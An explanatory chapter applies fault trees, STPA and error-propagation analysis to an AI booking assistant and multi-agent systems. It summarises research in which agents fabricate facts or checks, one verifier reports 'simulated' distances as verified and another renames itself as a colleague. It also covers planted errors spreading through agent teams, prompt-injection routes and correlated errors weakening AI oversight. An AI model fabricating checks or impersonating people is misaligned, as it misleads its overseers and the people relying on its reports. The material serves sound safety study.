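AECL drew a fault tree for the machine in March 1983. It included the event "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. For "Computer selects wrong mode" it gave 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. AECL justified neither number, and by the standards of NASA's later handbook both are fictitious or nearly so. The numbers may have come from AECL's stated assumptions. AECL left any remaining programming errors out of the analysis because it had tested the software extensively. It noted that software does not wear out and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and random disturbances such as alpha particles.

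On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software did not fully register the quick correction, and it set part of the machine for X-rays and part for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose. She was used to harmless stoppages (a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident.

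The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. After the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected a small switch, redesigned the hardware and claimed to have made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. The accident in Tyler, Texas, followed within a year.

AECL's fault tree included the event "computer selects wrong mode", so a reviewer who checked only the list of events would have passed it. But AECL left the design of the program itself out of the causes it considered for that event. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

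AECL's later analysis did include software, but it gave every kind of software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The rate was based on the machine's past performance, but it could not distinguish a harmless display error from a fatal one. The analysis was more useful for its list of ten hardware changes, including interlocks that did not depend on the computer. AECL had also announced a circuit that would stop the beam after one pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults, and it doesn't require anyone to know which software error will occur.

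### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position on the wing changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

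Whether one sensor was enough depended on how serious a false activation would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as only "major", a category with a usual limit of once per 100,000 flight hours. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with the ordinary trim controls.

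In October 2018 a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight sent MCAS a false reading that the nose was much too high. The pilots pulled the nose back up more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The same false reading also triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by activating MCAS without simulating the sensor fault that would trigger it. The test pilots therefore never faced the other alarms.

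A fault tree represents the crash as an AND gate with two inputs, a false sensor reading and a crew that fails to recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensor fails once per 100,000 flight hours and crews fail to recover once in 10,000 such cases. Multiplying the two gives one crash per billion flight hours, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. If the alarms confuse crews so badly that half of them fail to recover, the result is one crash per 200,000 flight hours. Both calculations use the same tree, but the second uses the chance that a crew fails given everything else the bad sensor does in the cockpit, rather than the chance that it fails in a quiet simulator.

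The booking tree gives a miss rate of 0.3 for the developer who approves database commands in Telegram. But a developer approving one clearly labelled test command will behave differently from one who receives thirty requests during an outage while customers complain. The miss rate needs to come from the second situation if that is when wrong commands are likely to arrive.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

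Both the Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents involved a failed part, a valve that stuck open in the first and a sensor that gave false readings in the second. Leveson's broader objection to fault trees is that an accident can happen even when every component does exactly what its designers specified. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in December 1999. The jolt of the unfolding legs triggered the touchdown sensors, and the software accepted the signal as a landing, as its design allowed. The engines most likely shut down about 40 metres above the ground.

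Leveson and Turner noted that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as an omitted condition, and that the coding error in the Therac-25 was fairly unusual. They concluded that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, because code that is harmless in one machine can be lethal in another.

The booking business could suffer an accident of this kind, in which no person or component makes an error. At 10:00 the assistant correctly lists twelve unpaid bookings and prepares a command to delete them by number. The reviewing model correctly finds that all twelve are unpaid. Two of the customers then pay. The developer reads the command carefully and approves it at 10:40, and the database deletes all twelve bookings, including the two that have been paid for.

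None of the tree's four basic events covers this case. It would be a single-event minimal cut set, because it can happen even when both checks work. If it happened once in 5,000 requests, it would add 0.0002 to the tree's total of 0.00018, more than doubling the risk. Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant if it doubled the total, so this one would meet their standard.

Once someone has thought of the late payment, though, it fits easily into the tree. Lewis and colleagues made this point when they defended fault tree analysis as "just an implementation of logic". They are right about what a tree can represent, but Leveson's objection is about how people look for causes. An analyst who asks "what could fail?" tends to list failures, and will probably not list a payment that arrives on time.

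### How STPA works

Leveson developed a different search procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) describes the accident model behind it as designed to find risks that arise from the complexity and interactions of software. STPA has four steps.

The analyst first defines the losses that the people responsible refuse to accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the booking business, one loss is that customers lose appointments they have paid for. The corresponding hazard is that the database shows a paid booking as cancelled.

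The next step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. Each controller gives commands to something below it, receives feedback, and acts on its own picture of the situation, which Leveson calls a process model. The developer directs the assistant, and the assistant changes the database. The reviewing model and the developer can both block a change. Drawing the feedback exposes a weakness, because the developer learns about the database only from the assistant's reports in Telegram. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with a light that showed the signal sent to a valve rather than the valve's position.

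In the third step, the analyst asks when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. STPA uses the same four prompts for every command.

| Prompt | Unsafe control action for "cancel this booking" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The assistant leaves a booking active after the customer has cancelled it, and the customer is charged |
| The controller gives the command | The assistant cancels a paid booking |
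| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant cancels an unpaid booking after the payment has arrived |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant deletes half of a group of linked records and leaves invoices without bookings |

The late payment appears in the third row because the prompt asks about timing, whether or not anything has failed.

The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command or why a safe command might have an unsafe effect. The assistant's information may be out of date, as with the late payment. It may have misunderstood the word "pending". It may follow instructions in a stranger's email, which in STPA's terms adds an unintended controller to the system. Each scenario leads to a requirement. For the late payment, the program that deletes bookings must recheck the payment status at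 the moment of deletion.

STPA produces no probabilities, so the developer still needs something like the fault tree to decide which requirement to meet first. STPA also depends on the diagram of the control structure. If the analyst leaves the payment company out of it, they may not think of any problems when prompted about timing.

Two recent papers apply STPA to AI agents. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) started from an existing safety argument about a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. He used it to list unsafe control actions and worked out causal scenarios for some of them. He found that STPA could identify causes that unstructured analysis might miss, and suggested that language models could do part of the work. This finding supports using STPA over no procedure, but it doesn't show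 that STPA would beat a carefully built fault tree.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's work, then turning the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce on data flows and sequences of tool calls. For the booking assistant, such a rule could forbid any deletion that does not immediately follow a payment check. The proposal is attractive because enforced rules don't rely on the model's judgement, though they can only cover hazards the analysis has found.

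### Can anyone list an AI system's failures in advance?

Gutfraind and Bier state the completeness objection in its most general form. Probabilistic risk assessment adds up frequency times consequences for every adverse event on a list:

R = Σ fᵢ · cᵢ

An event missing from the list adds nothing to this sum, however likely or severe it is. Gutfraind and Bier consider the approach impractical for systems built on language models, whose possible failures nobody can list in full, and especially impractical against attackers who adapt. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their outputs. Unlike a stopped pump, a plausible wrong answer may leave no record, so even past failures can be missing from the data.

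In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) agree that engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. But they think assessors can still search for hazards systematically and make rough estimates, provided they document the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

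Their search starts from aspects of the AI system instead of a list of familiar accidents. These are capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors also consider how aspects combine, and how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. A team that looks only for errors would miss the harm that competence makes possible. If the booking assistant is bad at writing database queries, it may delete the wrong bookings, but if it is good at them, an attacker who takes it over can extract every customer's records with one command.

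Assessors then trace causes in both directions, forward from an aspect to the harm it might cause and backward from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible. Working forward from shell access, the developer might identify the theft of customer records. Working backward from a customer who arrives to find no appointment, the developer might identify the late payment. Because the two searches start from different places, each may catch something the other misses. But people devised the categories, and an assessor can fill in every one and still miss an important hazard.

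Wisakanto and colleagues give their estimates as broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of single figures. A broad band can still be right when the analysis has missed a cause. Suppose the developer had reported the risk of losing paid bookings as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 requests. The original estimate of 0.00018 lies in that band, and so does the figure of 0.00038 that includes the late payment, so the omission would not have changed the reported answer. An omitted cause with a probability of 0.002 would have made it wrong.

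Ten separate risks in the same band can add up to a total in the next band up, so reporting only the highest band on the list can understate the total risk. A band that spans a factor of ten is also narrower than the range in WASH-1400, where the top was 25 times the bottom. Lewis and colleagues thought even that range was too small for reactors with known parts. An estimate for a new AI system may therefore have to span several bands. Such a wide estimate can still help someone choose between two designs, but it can't show that either is safe.

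Assessors also cannot finish the list before release. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the categories the developer has already defined. Their example is a model that can read very long inputs. The developer might have assumed that the model could help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, but a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. After discovering this new route to harm, the developer has to revise the whole risk model.

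In WASH-1400, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission could argue that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and that physicists knew what could melt it. Thousands of accident sequences had to pass through that one event, so the team could miss some and still analyse the last barriers. With an AI model that answers questions on any subject, no comparable event has to occur between its output and harm to society.

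The booking developer can build one by removing the assistant's direct access to the live database and making it send every cancellation through a small program. All routes to a wrongly cancelled booking then pass through that program, including those that nobody has listed. The program can check payments, limit how many bookings it cancels at once and keep cancelled bookings for thirty days. Gutfraind and Bier recommend measures of this type, such as fail-safe designs and safety margins, because they do not depend on a full list of causes. Keeping the cancelled bookings would let the developer restore them after a faulty query, a late payment or an unforeseen error, but it would not help if the assistant had already emailed the customer to say not to come.

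## How one error spreads through an AI system to an unsafe output

One error by the model can lead an AI assistant both to cancel a booking and to email the customer about it, but a safeguard on the database covers only the cancellation. To include this spread in a threat model, the developer needs to know how often the model makes the error and how often the rest of the system passes it on.

### Error rates as basic events

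A language model does not wear out like a pump. Its weights stay the same however many requests it handles, and whether it makes an error depends largely on its input. The basic event for a learned model is therefore a wrong output on an input drawn from a stated distribution, meaning the mix of inputs the model will meet in use. Its probability is an average over that mix:

p = Σ (share of inputs of type i × error rate on type i)

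Suppose 4% of the developer's requests involve deleting bookings, and the assistant omits a condition in 5% of those queries and in no others. The probability of a faulty query per request is then 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, the figure used in the cancelled-bookings tree. If deletions rise to 20% of requests in a busy season, the probability of this basic event rises fivefold to 0.01, even though the model hasn't changed.

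Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, built an early fault tree for medical imaging that included a learned model as one component among several. The top event was "wrong treatment" at a clinic where a model marks organs or tumours on scans. An OR gate showed that a problem with either the input or the model could cause a wrong output. An AND gate showed that this output could lead to wrong treatment only if physicians also failed to notice it. Mercolli and colleagues therefore argued that a clinic could use an unreliable model safely, but they warned against relying on a single check.

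They also showed why a good test score is not enough to set the probability. They trained a model to outline livers using scans of 131 patients, and it did well on test images. When they added noise barely visible to a person but calculated to mislead the model, the outline became clearly worse. The test score was accurate for ordinary scans but was little guide to how the model would perform on other kinds of input.

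### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the developer runs n test requests and the assistant gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

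After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, and after 1,500 it is 0.2%. To show that an error is rarer than one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The true rate may be far below the bound, because the bound only excludes rates that would have made a clean run unlikely.

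The tests must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes thirty requests and rewords each one fifty times to make 1,500 tests. If the assistant tends to get all the versions of a request right or all of them wrong, they provide little more evidence than thirty independent tests, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.2%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. If a share w of future requests is of a kind the tests never included, the developer knows nothing about the error rate on that share and has to allow for the worst:

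p ≤ (1 − w) × 3/n + w

If 1,500 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.2%, but it rises to about 1.2% if 1% of requests are unlike those tested. A new model version can invalidate the bound even if the requests stay the same. Mercolli and colleagues recommend that clinics keep their own test set, include corrupted and adversarial inputs in it, and repeat the tests regularly and after updates.

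Attackers weaken the bound most because they choose their inputs. A customer who finds one wording that misleads the assistant can use it in every email, and the error rate on that customer's emails may approach 100% while the average over all emails barely changes.

### Following one error through the booking assistant

In March the developer uses account 412 for test bookings, and the assistant saves a note about this in its long-term memory. In May the developer gives the account to a new client, a hair salon. In June the developer asks the assistant to delete all test bookings.

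| Stage | What happens to the error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The memory search returns the March note | A lookup of the account's current owner |
| Model | The assistant writes a correct query for the wrong account | The query's results, which include real payments |
| Review | The reviewing model compares the command with the request and the note, and passes it | A reviewing model that reads the account record as well |
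| Approval | The developer sees "delete 31 test bookings" and approves | A message that names the salon and its customers |
| Tool call | The database deletes the bookings | A program that refuses to delete paid bookings |
| Afterwards | The assistant emails the customers and saves a note that it has cleaned up test account 412 | A delay on outgoing emails, and a rule that every saved fact must have a source |

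This is a cascade, in which later parts of a system treat an error as valid input and pass it on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar path, in which a hallucination leads to an incorrect tool call and then affects later steps. In the salon case, only the note is wrong. The assistant and the reviewing model both work correctly, but from bad information, so improving either might not help.

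Looking up the account's owner near the start of the path stops the error before anything else depends on it, but works only against outdated ownership. Near the end, the program at the database stops any deletion of a paid booking, whatever caused it. The error is harder to find by the last stage because the memory contains two notes that appear to confirm each other.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

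Longer tasks have more steps where an error can occur. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In a fault tree, this is an OR gate with 100 inputs, each with a probability of 0.01. The chance of failure is about 63%, too high for the rare-event approximation.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen probability of success s, given a success rate of p per step:

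H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps therefore allows a task ten times as long.

Their experiment shows how far real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that matched words to numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

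Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns, and found that the more errors a model's history contained, the more it made later. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not, and the best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These figures are for 2025 models, so they will have dated faster than the method. An analyst building a fault tree therefore can't assume, without testing, that step 80 is as reliable as step 1.

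Correction at every step can prevent errors from accumulating. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a model for one move at a time and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is:

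1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the error rate is about one in a million per move, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The researchers completed the puzzle without an error, using small models that did not reason before answering.

The result depends on the task dividing into tiny steps, each with one correct answer and all the information needed to find it. Voting would not have saved the salon's bookings, because if the assistant had written the deletion query a hundred times and relied on the March note each time, every version would have named the wrong account.

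### Errors planted in teams of agents

Developers often divide work among several agents, partly hoping that one will notice another's mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting one error in each of six multi-agent frameworks, the software that connects agents and routes their messages. LangChain and MetaGPT passed work along a chain. LangGraph and CrewAI had a central agent that directed the others, while AutoGen and CAMEL let all agents read a shared conversation. Each team had three or four agents, usually including one assigned to review the work.

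The planted error was a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. The researchers put it in the first agent's instructions and counted another agent as affected if it used or relied on the notice, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it. The error reached every agent in five frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in LangChain. Having a reviewer did not reliably stop it from spreading.

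These figures are close to a worst case because the notice was part of the models' instructions, which they are trained to follow. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues sent a false claim as an ordinary message, running each combination of framework, task type and wording 60 times. The bare claim reached the final output in under 12% of runs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where the rate was 46.7%. When the researchers presented the claim as a matter of company policy or compliance, it reached the final output in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

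Agents often filter out an error, but much less often when it looks like an instruction from someone in charge. A model's accidental mistake probably falls between these cases, because it comes from a trusted agent in the right tone and format but doesn't usually cite company policy.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In LangGraph, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A developer who can add only one check to a team with a central agent should put it on that agent's output.

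Xie and colleagues also modelled the spread in the way epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, every affected agent has a probability β of passing the error to each agent that reads its messages, and an affected agent drops the error with probability δ. An agent that reads several affected colleagues is at greater risk, since any of them may convince it. With the β of 0.37 that the researchers estimated for agents that all read one another, one affected colleague gives a 37% chance of adopting the error in a round, and four give 84%. A small error tends to grow at first if:

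β × ρ > δ

ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a central agent with four workers. For a one-way chain it is 0, however readily the agents believe each other. The rule is therefore no use for one-way chains, even though the planted error spread through both of them. Xie and colleagues call the rule a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

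*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute for organisations that control all of their own agents, lists related causes: agents may misinterpret or lose information when they communicate, reinforce each other's errors when they should judge independently, or fail on the same inputs because they are built on similar models. The follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), adds the lack of a quick test of correctness. Agents do well at programming partly because faulty code soon fails. A long-range plan has no known correct answer to check against, so an early mistake affects every later step.

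The booking assistant does both kinds of task. A deployment script with an error will usually crash, but a query for the wrong account runs normally.

### Where failed runs went wrong

Experiments with planted errors show that a cascade can happen, but not where errors begin in ordinary work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for these origins in records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and anything in between that contradicted the error.

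The errors began a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. In 42% of the runs, the original error was a bad decision by an agent with adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

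An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that kept the old belief. The researchers judged that restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so restoring a saved copy would have repeated it.

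One reason for caution is that a language model, Claude, did the annotation, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the step that human annotators had called decisive. Another reason is that the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which an agent used the evidence and removed the error would probably have succeeded, so it would not be included. The study therefore shows what failed runs have in common, but not how often agents recover.

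*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used a different kind of test, for unsafe behaviour, and also found early errors. In 93 of 170 unsafe episodes, the model made its first unsafe decision or tool call within its first two turns. Shorter tasks would have prevented few of those failures, because errors had hardly any steps in which to accumulate.

Experiments with a defence support Wang and colleagues' point about removing the error. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message between agents into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends back any that conflict. At its strictest setting, the filter kept the false claim out of the final output in 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents simply reviewed their own work, but it used several times as much computation. When they left detection on but turned off blocking, the figure fell to 3.1%, barely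 better than no defence. In the booking business, a warning in Telegram that account 412 has a new owner will achieve little unless something also stops the deletion and corrects the March note.

### Loops, memory and order

An ordinary fault tree can't contain the loop in which the salon's loss produces another false note and makes the next loss more likely.

One solution is to *unroll* the loop. The analyst draws a copy of the tree for each request and connects the memory at the end of one request to the start of the next. The connections then run only forward in time. Suppose each request has a 0.1% chance of adding a false entry to a clean memory and a 1% chance of correcting one that is already there. If m is the probability that the memory is false before a request, the probability before the next one is:

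m × 0.99 + (1 − m) × 0.001

Suppose also that the assistant misreads an instruction with a probability of 0.001 when its memory is clean and 0.05 when it is not. All of these figures are invented.

| Requests handled | Probability that memory is false | Probability of misreading the next instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 50 (one day) | 0.039 | 0.0029 |
| 500 (ten days) | 0.091 | 0.0054 |

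Within ten days, a fault tree drawn on the first morning would understate the probability of this cause by a factor of five. The unrolled tree can also be used to estimate the effect of cleaning the memory. If regular checks raised the chance of correcting a false entry to 10% per request, the probability of a misreading would level off at about 0.0015.

Unrolling requires a fixed number of steps, which an agent may not have. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat such loops separately from cascades when they search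 a record for the cause of a failure. They can trace a cascade by following false information from one step to the next. In a loop the agent may only repeat the same attempt, so they look for repeated actions that make no progress. A limit on the number of steps would end the waiting and determine how many copies of the tree the analyst should draw.

When the order of events matters, the analyst can use a dynamic fault tree with a priority AND gate. Suppose the database keeps deleted bookings for 30 days. The loss becomes permanent if this period ends before anyone notices the deletion. Both events will almost certainly happen eventually, so an ordinary AND gate would give a probability close to 1. If there is a 10% chance each day that somebody notices, the probability that nobody notices within 30 days is 0.9^30, or about 4%. With a seven-day period, it would be 48%. The analyst could put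 the 4% into an ordinary tree as a basic event, but would have to calculate it separately first.

Software often solves a dynamic tree by listing every state the system can be in and the rate of each transition between states. Twenty events that have each either happened or not produce more than a million states, and tracking the order of events adds more. The developer would do better to use this method only for a few questions where order changes the answer, such as how long to keep deleted bookings, and use an ordinary tree for the rest.

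## Why redundant checks fail together

The reviewing model and the developer both let the assistant delete the salon's bookings because both relied on the same outdated note. The cancelled-bookings tree treats their misses as independent. Multiplying the reviewing model's miss rate of 0.2 by the developer's 0.3 then implies that only 6% of wrong commands get past both.

That multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent. Otherwise the AND gate needs conditional probabilities:

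P(T) = P(wrong command) × P(reviewer misses | wrong command) × P(developer misses | wrong command that the reviewer missed)

Two checks can be statistically dependent even if they never interact. Suppose one in five wrong commands is hard to spot, and that for any single command the two checks miss independently. This figure, like all those for the booking business, is invented.

| Wrong commands | Share | Reviewing model misses | Developer misses | Both miss |
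|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to spot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Easy to spot | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| All | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The average miss rates are still 0.2 and 0.3, but both checks now miss 15% of wrong commands instead of 6%. If r and d are the two miss rates for a given command, then averaged over all commands:

P(both miss) = mean(r) × mean(d) + covariance(r, d)

The covariance is positive whenever the same commands tend to be hard for both checks. The tree leaves it out.

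### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. If the analyst can name that reason, it belongs in the tree as its own basic event. The event "Memory holds a false note about the account" would almost be a single-event cut set, because once the note was wrong, neither check was likely to stop the deletion.

For shared causes that nobody has named, reactor analysts often use the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two identical pumps fails with probability q when the plant needs it. The model assumes that a fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable both pumps at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error repeated on each. The rest are independent:

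P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the result is about one in 10,000. If the pumps failed independently, it would be one in a million. Adding a third pump would reduce the independent estimate to one in a billion but leave the beta-factor estimate at about one in 10,000, because the shared causes would disable that pump too. More elaborate versions of the model allow for causes that disable only two of the three pumps.

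Analysts estimate β from records of past failures, which the booking developer doesn't have. The β model also assumes that the components are similar, and a language model and a tired person are not. Conditional miss rates suit this tree better, but the developer can expect the same pattern as with the pumps, where even a small shared fraction soon outweighs the product of two small probabilities.

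### Independently written programs

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions on the same input, and taking a majority vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs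 and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. That is about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts.

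About half the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, as in the invented table of hard and easy commands.

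Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed on about 37. Multiplying the failure rates, as if the programs failed independently, would have given about one, overestimating the benefit of voting more than thirtyfold. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others.

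*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Switching language or vendor did not make the failures independent. Shape of Code reports that two or more programs failed together on 426 inputs in Pascal and 424 in each of the other languages. If the failures had been independent, the expected counts would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The similar observed counts suggest that much the same inputs caused failures in every language.

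### Shared errors among language models

The booking developer might hope that a reviewing model from a different company will make different mistakes from the assistant. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

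In the smaller set, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a second model that gives the same wrong answer as the first won't catch the error.

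Using a model from a different company helped only a little. In a regression that controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company had an agreement rate 7 percentage points higher in the larger set and 2 points higher in the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A more capable reviewing model will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may therefore be errors that a capable assistant also makes.

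Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The researchers corrected for this with:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

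A κ of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and agree on 91% of them. Independent models would agree on 82%, so κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

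Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without access to the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, as measured by κ, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models were also more similar to the judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model only 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

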